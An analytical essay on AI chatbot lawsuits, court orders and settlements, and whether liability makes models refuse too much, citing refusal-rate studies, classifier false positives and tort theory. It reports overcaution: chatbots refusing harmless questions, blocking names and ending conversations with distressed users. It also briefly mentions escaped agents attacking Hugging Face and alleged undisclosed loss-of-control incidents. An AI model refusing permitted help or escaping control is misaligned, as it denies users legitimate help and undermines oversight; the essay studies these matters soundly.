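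Calvert's worry is most convincing where a judge has to decide what people will see or read. *Near* shows how easily a vague word like "nuisance" can be used to silence critics. But Biedscheid refused the requests that would have most directly required him to decide what people see or read, because they would "likely violate" both laws. Most of what he did order concerned contact with strangers, notifications and warnings. Calvert's objection is stronger against his chatbot order, and would be stronger still against an order that tried to set a model's tone.

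Courts also differ on who can bring nuisance claims. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against Meta, TikTok and others, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Would a federal ban on state AI laws stop these suits?

Congress can override state law, and some of its members want to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution does.

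Most of these suits don't rely on AI laws. The Raines, for example, sued under general product liability, negligence and consumer-protection law. Whether a future federal statute would block such claims could depend on how it describes the state rules it bans. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), about a heart catheter that burst, the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" also blocked ordinary injury suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), about a boat propeller, it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" did not block them.

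The White House's 2026 framework for a federal law would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but would stop them from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of a model. The Raines' claims would probably survive under such a law. The claims in Jane Doe's case and over the Florida State shooting are less likely to survive, because a third party committed the crimes.

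In June 2026, 44 state attorneys general opposed a House bill on children's safety that critics saw as an attempt to shut down state action, according to *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*, a newsletter from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. Other members of Congress instead support the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims sue developers, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes.

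### What a company can give up in a settlement

A company that settles can waive its objections under the First Amendment and Section 230.

Families sued Meta and other platforms with claims similar to those the states brought against Meta. In November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order granting and denying in part* held that Section 230 barred the families' claims over the lack of default time limits and late-night blocks. In August 2026, she approved a settlement between the states and Meta that limits teenagers to two hours a day and closes the apps at midnight. Because Meta had agreed to these terms, she never had to decide whether she could have imposed them.

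Courts hold speakers to their promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had named him after promising not to, reasoning that the papers had accepted the restriction themselves. But consent doesn't show that a term is wise, or that the plaintiff would have won. DiResta points out in *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* that the Trump administration, by then a political ally of the plaintiffs, agreed to a consent decree in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about government pressure on social media companies, after the Supreme Court had found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

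The users haven't waived any rights. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe had sued OpenAI, so the company defended the case while he lost access. Locking him out for a few weeks seems justified given the threats she described, but he should have a chance to respond before a court makes the order permanent.

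Ordinary users would have a harder time making a First Amendment claim. OpenAI is a private company and can restrict ChatGPT without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, so users would have to argue that a state had pressured the company into it. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech they dislike, but a lawsuit with good evidence is not obviously coercion. The simplest protection is for the judge to invite comments from users before approving the deal, but Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's on the day the parties filed it.

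### One state's order, everyone's chatbot

Biedscheid had power only over accounts in New Mexico and took that limit seriously. He let Facebook keep encrypted messages partly because they benefit people elsewhere. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director notes flaw in Meta's threats in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo said leaving the state, as Meta had threatened, was technically feasible but would have made matters even messier.

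States may affect business elsewhere to some extent. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms are in other states. Similarly, Florida can probably set conditions for chatbots that people use in Florida, even if OpenAI finds it easier to make the same changes everywhere. Florida's request that OpenAI stop developing new models is more like ordering farmers in Iowa to stop raising pigs. California has a stronger position in its suit over internal testing because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

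An order's reach also depends on which part of the system it changes. OpenAI could turn on a crisis message, an age check or special instructions only for users who appear to be in Florida. But it can't retrain a model for one state's users without running a separate model for them, so a term that requires retraining will in practice apply to everyone.

Conflicting orders would be worse than strict ones. Suppose one state requires a chatbot to end any conversation about suicide methods, and another requires it to keep the person talking until a counselor joins. The company could follow each state's rule within that state, but it would have to guess which rule applies to a teenager who is traveling or using a virtual private network. A performance standard would reduce the conflict, because if two states set different maximum failure rates, the company could satisfy both by meeting the stricter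 one.

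## Does fear of liability make models refuse too much?

A common objection to suing AI developers is that they will respond by making their models refuse anything sensitive. A developer that is liable for harmful answers but loses little from needless refusals has a reason to make its models refuse doubtful requests.

Doctors, drug companies and websites have all reacted to legal risk with roughly this kind of overcaution, though the effect on doctors seems fairly small. The evidence on AI models is mixed. Character.AI closed its main feature to minors after families sued, while ChatGPT began answering more of the harmless questions about suicide and fewer of the dangerous ones.

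### How a developer picks a threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates, for each request, the chance *r* that an answer would contribute to serious harm. The developer chooses a threshold *t*, and the model refuses every request whose *r* is higher. The cost to the developer is

C(*t*) = L × A(*t*) + v × B(*t*)

where A is the number of harmful answers the model gives and B is the number of harmless requests it refuses. L is what a harmful answer costs the developer on average in legal fees, settlements and damages. v is what the developer loses by refusing a harmless request, since some annoyed users cancel or switch to a competitor.

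A lower threshold means fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals. The total is smallest if the model refuses whenever the expected liability, *r* × L, is greater than the expected loss from refusing, (1 − *r*) × v. That gives

*t* = v / (v + L)

As an invented example, suppose answering a request is worth 2 cents to the developer (v) and a harmful answer costs it an average of $20 in liability (L). L is low because most harmful answers never lead to a lawsuit. The model then refuses requests with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If a wave of lawsuits raises L to $200, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the model starts refusing requests that are up to ten times less likely to cause harm.

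The old threshold may have been too lax, so this doesn't prove that the model now refuses too much. The best threshold for society would be u / (u + H), where H is the whole harm and u is the whole value of an answer, including what the user gains. If H is $200 and u is 10 cents, that threshold is about 1 in 2,000. A developer that pays $20 per harmful answer refuses too little, and one that pays $200 refuses too much. In general, a developer refuses too much if it bears a larger share of the harm than of the lost value.

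Lawsuits make developers bear more of the harm from their models' answers, but not the value users lose when a model refuses. A user who was refused would have to prove that an answer would have helped and that the developer owed them one, so hardly anyone sues over a refusal. Competition for users, however, pushes developers to refuse less. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology questions, notes that leading developers openly compete to lower their rates of false refusal.

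The formula leaves out that a developer can pay for a better classifier, which reduces both kinds of error, and that a refusal can do harm. These omissions matter in the suicide cases.

### Doctors whose patients can't sue

Economists have studied the same incentive in hospitals. They use the term "defensive medicine" for tests and treatments that protect the doctor more than the patient. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent relative to other states. Deaths and serious complications barely changed, which suggests the extra care had done little good.

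The US military offers a cleaner comparison. Active-duty service members can't sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on its bases, some patients had to switch to civilian ones and gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences and found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduces inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Such studies are rare because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar ones can't, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains.

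Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found the opposite for childbirth, where immunity increased the use of cesarean sections. Fear of liability therefore doesn't always lead to more treatment. Its effect may depend on which choice a doctor finds easier to defend in court, and the same could be true of a chatbot if people began to sue over refusals.

The size of the effect is also debatable. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, contrasted the 5 percent figure with a 2009 Congressional Budget Office estimate that a package of tough liability reforms would cut costs by only 0.3 percent by reducing defensive medicine. The two figures measure different things, because most of those reforms would only have limited lawsuits, while the military rule blocks them completely.

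Doctors' response to liability is an imperfect guide to how AI developers will respond. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually gets paid for it, whereas a developer that refuses a harmless request may lose a customer. That should make developers less defensive than doctors. But malpractice insurance pays most of a doctor's damages, while a large developer may have to pay its own, which could make it more defensive.

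### A safe drug disappears for 30 years

A company may stop selling a product when it is not worth the lawsuits, as Merrell Dow did in 1983 with Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that tens of millions of women had taken. Parents had sued the company, claiming the drug caused birth defects. By the early 1990s, more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had failed to show that it did, and Merrell eventually won nearly all the cases.

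Winning in court was still expensive, and L in the formula includes the cost of defending a safe product. Bendectin was an old drug with limited sales, so v was modest. Competition didn't help American patients either, because any other company selling the same pills would have faced the same suits. After the withdrawal, birth defects did not become noticeably rarer, while hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. Canadian women could buy an equivalent drug throughout. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination again in 2013 under the name Diclegis.

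Losing Bendectin may have hurt patients less than people often assume. In 2018, Persaud and colleagues reanalyzed the trial behind the drug's 2013 approval and questioned whether the drug relieves nausea enough for women to notice, though such doubts were not why Bendectin left the market.

No developer is likely to withdraw a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over fear of liability. A small feature for a risky group of users is much more likely to be withdrawn, as Bendectin was.

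### Copyright notices that nobody checks

Copyright law gives websites an even more lopsided incentive. Since 1998, an American website that hosts or links to its users' material has been able to avoid liability for their infringements if it promptly removes whatever a copyright owner complains about. A website that ignores a valid complaint risks damages of up to $150,000 per work, but it risks almost nothing by removing lawful material. Users can object to a removal, though few do.

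Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from a set of 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2 percent, the material clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. That would be about 4.5 million requests in the full set. In 28.4 percent, something else raised clear questions about whether the request was valid.

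Google may have rejected some of these faulty requests, so the share of wrongful removals was probably lower. But the researchers also interviewed people at smaller services, and some said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they could not risk a lawsuit. Large companies on both sides had automated the process, much as the opioid distributors automated their refusals.

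### The names ChatGPT would not write

The clearest link between legal complaints and a chatbot's refusals involves a handful of names that ChatGPT would not write. In late November 2024, users noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment accusation.

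OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and the company lifted that block. Guido Scorza, an Italian privacy official, had asked for the removal of his data under European privacy law, so not every block came from a defamation complaint.

The formula predicts this behavior well. Few people ask about a mayor in rural Australia, so the block cost OpenAI very little, while a defamation suit could have cost it a lot. But other people are also called Brian Hood, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to write the pupil's school report. A website owner could also have hidden the name in a page to stop ChatGPT from summarizing it.

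Refusing to write the name was also much broader than the problem required. After the Hamburg court's order against xAI, Grok could answer correctly about Campact and didn't have to avoid the subject. Still, the refusals covered few names and barely affected ordinary users.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI made a far bigger change in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, when it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban would take effect by November 25, and until then the company would limit their chat time, starting at two hours a day. They could still use characters to make things like stories and videos.

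The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers even if every content filter worked. By then it also faced several lawsuits. By its own account, fewer than 10 percent of its users had given an age under 18, so it could end these conversations without losing most of its business.

This refusal was very broad, since a 16-year-old who wanted to practice Spanish with a character lost access along with one in distress. Whether it was too much depends on how the conversations affected teenagers overall, which nobody has measured. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but the regulators' questions might have been enough to prompt it.

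### What OpenAI changed after the Raines sued

OpenAI changed ChatGPT many times in the year after August 2025, and only some of the changes restricted it.

| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adjusts the thresholds for blocking content | More blocked answers |
| September 2025 | Starts to send some conversations about acute distress to reasoning models; adds parental controls | Different answers; more limits for some teenagers |
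| October 2025 | Retrains the default model on conversations about distress | Better answers, by OpenAI's measure |
| October 2025 | Promises to relax restrictions for adults | Fewer refusals |
| January 2026 | Predicts users' ages | More limits for anyone who seems under 18 |
| March 2026 | Shelves its planned "adult mode" | Limits on erotica stay |
| August 2026 | Launches a separate version for teenagers | More limits, with automatic placement |

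OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In it, the company admitted that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and promised to adjust the thresholds. Adjusting thresholds is the mechanism in the formula, though OpenAI presented the change as correcting an error.

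A week later, OpenAI released a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing some sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning and, according to the company, apply its safety rules more consistently. Routing takes more computing time but doesn't require a refusal.

The best evidence that ChatGPT became too cautious comes from Sam Altman. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He posted this seven weeks after the Raines sued, which suggests that pressure from users can work quickly. Altman did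 not mention liability, but he had good reasons not to while OpenAI was being sued.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode, which would have allowed erotica, and then shelved it in March 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported. Another problem was that OpenAI's age prediction misjudged about one user in ten in internal tests (The Next Web, 2026). Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

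OpenAI most openly accepts unnecessary restrictions in its age prediction system. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system uses signals such as the time of day when someone is active, and defaults to the safer experience when the prediction is uncertain. That version's restrictions include limits on graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. An adult can regain full access by taking a selfie for an outside verification company. Since August 2026, anyone the system predicts is under 18 automatically gets the teenagers' version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

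OpenAI did not mention lawsuits in its announcement of age prediction, but Panzer (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the company had faced seven suits over psychological harm in 2025.

The retraining had a different aim. OpenAI released the new default model on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found that 91 percent of the new model's answers met the company's standard, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, so these figures are weak evidence of safety. But the standard requires a good answer, so a model that refused everything would presumably fail it.

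In a 2026 update, OpenAI also tried to make ChatGPT's caution more selective by using "safety summaries" to help the model recognize risks that become clear only over time. In the company's tests, everyday answers stayed about the same, and users had no meaningful preference between versions with and without the summaries.

### More harmless answers, fewer dangerous ones

The most useful comparison for judging whether refusals rose uses 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had rated by how risky a direct answer would be. Researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times in October 2024, ten months before the Raines sued. Cantor, Huang and colleagues repeated the questions in March 2026 with newer models and added Grok and Llama (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026).

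The table shows how often ChatGPT's models gave direct answers through the developer interface. The 2024 figures are from 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, and the 2026 figures are averages of the results Cantor and colleagues list for each question.

| Risk of a direct answer | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% |
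| Low | 73% | 100% |
| High | 78% | 61% |
| Very high | 0% | Under 1% |

ChatGPT refused more of the high-risk questions than before, but none of the low-risk ones. If fear of liability had simply lowered its threshold for refusing, it would have refused more questions in both of the middle rows. In 2024 it was reluctant to recommend online resources for people with suicidal thoughts, but in 2026 it recommended some every time.

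Gemini changed even more. In 2024 it directly answered only 25 percent of the very-low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Ryan McBain, who led the first study, told the Associated Press in a story published by The Standard that Google might have "gone overboard". By March 2026 Gemini answered nearly all of these questions. Google was a defendant in Garcia's case for most of the time between the tests, so the lawsuit evidently didn't stop it from letting Gemini answer more of them.

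These comparisons have weaknesses. The 2024 test used GPT-4o mini, a small model, while the 2026 test used GPT-5.3. The researchers changed how they graded the answers between the tests. The low-risk and high-risk groups contain only five questions each, so one question can move its group's average by 20 points. All the questions were single messages, so the results are weak evidence about the long conversations in the Raines' case.

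The chatbots were also more cautious on their public websites. ChatGPT's website answered the high-risk questions 41 percent of the time. In 100 attempts, Grok's website never gave a direct answer to a user who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, although the model answered directly every time through the developer interface. Something xAI added around the model was probably responsible. This is a bad case of over-refusal, but OpenAI has faced many more suits over suicides than xAI, and ChatGPT's website answered the same message 95 times out of 100.

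No study separates the effect of liability from the other events of these months. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about their companion chatbots, and in October California passed a law that requires such chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. Newspapers around the world covered the Raines' story, and developers were replacing their models every few months. A researcher could run archived models from several developers on the same questions and check whether each developer's models changed after a suit. But suits are publicized the day they are filed, so this design could not fully isolate the effect of fearing damages.

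### Which part of the system refuses

General tests of over-refusal use prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The older tests have become too easy for the newest models. On a harder set, Anthropic's Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6 percent of prompts, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). A separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent, and the model itself refused the other 6.2 percent.

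About three quarters of the over-refusal came from a classifier whose threshold engineers can change without retraining the model. A developer could retrain the model to be more helpful and tighten the classifier in the same month, so a study of whether a lawsuit made a chatbot more cautious should record what blocked each request.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how testers count refusals. Across a larger mix of prompts, some of them harmful, a program that searched for typical refusal phrases counted 32.8 percent of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals. A grader that assessed the whole answer counted 20.9 percent, because the model often began as if refusing and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search counted 7.0 percent and the grader 11.5 percent, because the model tends to refuse in a conversational tone, which the phrase search can miss.

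*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well balanced on one set of prompts and refuse far too much on another. It also compared two AI graders, whose scores had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline cases. This suggests that over-refusal may be easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance, although two graders can share the same mistake. Courts and plaintiffs have so far focused much more on harmful compliance.

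None of these tests compares the same developers' models before and after the lawsuits, so they can't show whether the lawsuits made models refuse more often overall.

### Ending every flagged conversation

Suppose a court or a nervous developer adopted a simple version of the Raines' request for automatic endings: *end any conversation that a classifier flags for self-harm.*

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Imagine a classifier that catches 99 percent of those users and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, which would be very good for a task this difficult. Among a million users, the results would be:

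| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,485 | 9,985 | 11,470 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 988,515 | 988,530 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 87 percent of the flagged users (9,985 out of 11,470) would not be at risk. OpenAI reported roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so ChatGPT would wrongly cut off about 8 million people a week.

False alarms outnumber real cases because so few users are at risk. If engineers reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent without missing any more at-risk users, the share of flags that are wrong would fall to 40 percent. In practice, a stricter setting usually misses more people who need help. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

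Most of those 9,985 people will never sue, but each of the 15 people the classifier missed could be the subject of a lawsuit. A court order that set a minimum detection rate but no maximum false-alarm rate, much like Meta's one-way limits on age checks, would add to this imbalance.

Whether 87 percent is too high depends on what happens after the flag. Adding a crisis number barely inconveniences a user, and someone whose conversation moves to a more careful model may not notice. Ending the conversation is much more disruptive, and it may also be the wrong response for the 1,485 people whom the classifier flagged correctly.

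### What clinicians think about ending the conversation

Clinicians mostly advise against withdrawing from someone who mentions suicide. Research in clinical settings has found that asking people about it does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A review of nearly 50 years of trials found that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. Both findings appear in Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*.

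Judd and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a freely available research model. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the therapists assessed each reply. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it invited the person to keep talking only 14 percent of the time. Invitations became rarer as the person revealed more. When the seventh message mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8 percent, about a sixth of what it would have been at the start.

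The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released this model months before the Raines sued, and the institute has much less to fear from such lawsuits than OpenAI does. The model's withdrawal probably came from ordinary safety training, so fear of liability can't be the only cause of this kind of over-refusal.

Some evidence from patients also supports this. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites one in which safety features harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, three patients reported worse suicidal thoughts after using chatbots, and several described replies that felt dismissive. The numbers are small, and people who already feel rejected may be more likely to find a reply dismissive.

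A crisis number is worth showing, but replacing the conversation with one may not help much either. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), by a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls this the standard "safe response" but finds little evidence that it works. In the only study of uptake he found, about a third of users said they would follow through. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that a chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

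OpenAI already has a method, called safe completions, for withholding dangerous details without refusing to talk. It trains the model to give as much help as it safely can, even if that is only a partial or general answer. The model could also ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and help them contact someone they trust.

A chatbot still doesn't have to keep talking forever. In Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinicians Frances and Whiteside discuss a young woman who asked her chatbot to improve her suicide note. They suggest that a chatbot should decline to act as a therapist and should help the user work out whom to talk to. They also want AI companies to fund crisis services so that a person is available to take over.

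That makes the Raines' demand more reasonable. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, which is the failure the Raines allege. The research on talking about suicide involved trained people, who don't have this problem, and no study has tracked how chatbots affect young people's risk over time. If a developer can't show that its model stays safe after hundreds of messages, there is a good case for stopping the model at that point and bringing in a human. The case for ending the conversation at the first mention of suicide is much weaker.

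Clinicians also disagree about individual replies. When OpenAI had them judge whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If an order made a developer liable for every reply that some expert would criticize, the developer's safest choice would be to have the model not reply at all.

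## Should safety rules come from lawsuits or from legislatures?

A developer that can't predict which AI replies a jury will blame it for might prefer a statute that lists its duties in advance. Legislators can also hear from competing companies and from users with no complaint, who usually don't take part in lawsuits. But legislators often know less about a product than the company that sells it, and sometimes they never act.

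### Paying afterwards or setting rules beforehand

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: making companies pay for harm afterwards (liability) and setting safety rules beforehand (regulation). He named four factors that determine which works better. The last two columns below apply them to AI.

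| Factor | Liability works better if | Harm to one chatbot user | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than the government | Favors liability, since developers have the logs and test results | Unclear; developers know most, but nobody knows much |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Favors liability for OpenAI, regulation for a small company | Favors regulation |
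| Chance of a suit | Victims usually sue | Mixed; families sue over deaths, but few people sue over lesser harm | Favors regulation |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases arise | Mixed | Favors liability |

Injunctions combine features of lawsuits and regulation. A judge who writes one has to know which safeguard will work, as a regulator does, but can act only if someone sues. An injunction can therefore have the weaknesses of both, although it may keep a harm from happening again.

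*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) recommends raising damages when companies often escape liability. If only a share *q* of harms leads to a payment, the award should be 1/*q* times the harm. For example, if only 1 in 20 people seriously harmed by a chatbot won a payment, a court would have to award $200 million for a $10 million harm to make the developer's expected cost equal the harm. Few judges would allow that without proof of outrageous conduct.

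Lawsuits are also expensive. For every dollar a victim receives, the two sides and the courts spend about another dollar or more on the case. Insurance compensates people much more cheaply, so Shavell concludes that liability must be justified mainly by making companies more careful.

Shavell thought that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither is always better and that using both usually works best. Using both seems right for chatbots. A developer may know of a danger that no legislator has thought of, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act. But a small developer could run out of money long before it had fully paid for a serious accident, so liability alone isn't enough.

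### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can deal with catastrophes too. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with three writers who see lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives.

Weil was due to present a version of his plan in February 2026 that has three parts, according to Harvard College (2026). Developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. They would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to account for disasters that no company could pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building the most advanced models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

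The punitive damages are the most original part of Weil's proposal. Weil's example in Noema is an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that. Once the developer faces bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse.

Weil would therefore make the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident that it can afford and that came from the same kind of danger. In a simplified form, the punitive award would be

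D = (*c* × H) / *n*

where *c* is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and *n* is the chance of the smaller accident. If *c* is 1 in 100,000 and H is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million. If *n* is 1 in 100, the award is $10 billion. The developer then expects to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause, which *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives as the goal.

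The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a candidate, since escaped agents did limited damage but could perhaps have done much more. However, courts have no good way to choose between conflicting expert estimates of *c*. If one expert puts it at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the award for the same accident would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $1 trillion by the second.

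Existing law is another obstacle. The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that a punitive award should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, the limit would be about $50 million. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which lists the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law.

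In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works badly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. Liability also can't make the first lab to push ahead pay for the harm that follows when its rivals speed up and take less care.

In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large one. He would therefore give the most weight to accidents that companies can prevent only by also reducing the larger danger. This is sensible in principle, but it requires somebody to estimate another number.

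Companies could also hide accidents. California already alleges that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents of lost control. If each incident could cost billions, developers would have a much stronger reason to hide them. Weil's plan would therefore need a law requiring developers to report near misses, and someone to check that they do.

### What the tobacco settlement changed

The 1998 tobacco settlement is the best-known American case of states making rules for a whole industry through lawsuits. From 1995, states sued the cigarette companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, had spent on smokers. The companies first tried to settle through an act of Congress, but the bill failed. In November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the other four having already settled separately. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in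 *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put total payments at about $250 billion over 25 years.

The agreement banned marketing aimed at young people, including the use of cartoon characters. It also banned outdoor ads, branded merchandise and paid appearances in films. Anyone could check most of these terms by looking around, and the companies largely complied. In 2005 dollars, their spending on outdoor ads fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005. Their total spending on marketing that didn't lower the price fell from about $1.9 billion to under $800 million.

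But the companies tripled their spending on price discounts and payments to retailers, from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. A chatbot developer banned from using one method of holding users' attention could similarly rely more on another.

*Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation* (Luff, 2015) reports that the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 15.7 percent in 2013. It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the marketing limits, because the payments also added about 40 cents, or 18 percent, to the price of a pack. By the usual estimates, that increase alone would cut sales by 7 to 13 percent.

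Viscusi and Hersch cite a 2004 study by Sloan and Trogdon, which found that the agreement as a whole reduced smoking by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5 percent among older adults. The price could therefore explain most or all of the effect. The marketing limits may still have worked, since a teenager who never sees Joe Camel might start smoking later or not at all. Most states also raised their own cigarette taxes in these years, which makes the long decline even harder to explain.

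To get their full share of the money, states passed laws that charged companies outside the settlement the same amount per pack, including companies that hadn't existed during the alleged wrongdoing. New companies therefore couldn't undercut the ones the states had sued. The Cato Institute, which favors free markets, published a critique calling this a barrier to entry.

The effect on competition was smaller than critics feared. Philip Morris had 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005, and Viscusi and Hersch found no firm evidence of serious harm. They suspected that the advertising limits had helped keep market shares stable.

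The worst result was how the states used the tobacco settlement money. From 2000 to 2005, they put 23 percent of it toward budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent toward reducing tobacco use, slightly less than they gave to tobacco farmers and tobacco-growing regions.

The tobacco payments also gave states a reason to protect the industry. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion over "light" cigarettes. Some states had sold bonds backed by their future payments, and those bonds lost 20 percent of their value because investors feared the company couldn't pay. States that expect ten years of payments from Meta could have similarly mixed motives.

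### Viscusi's objection and two replies

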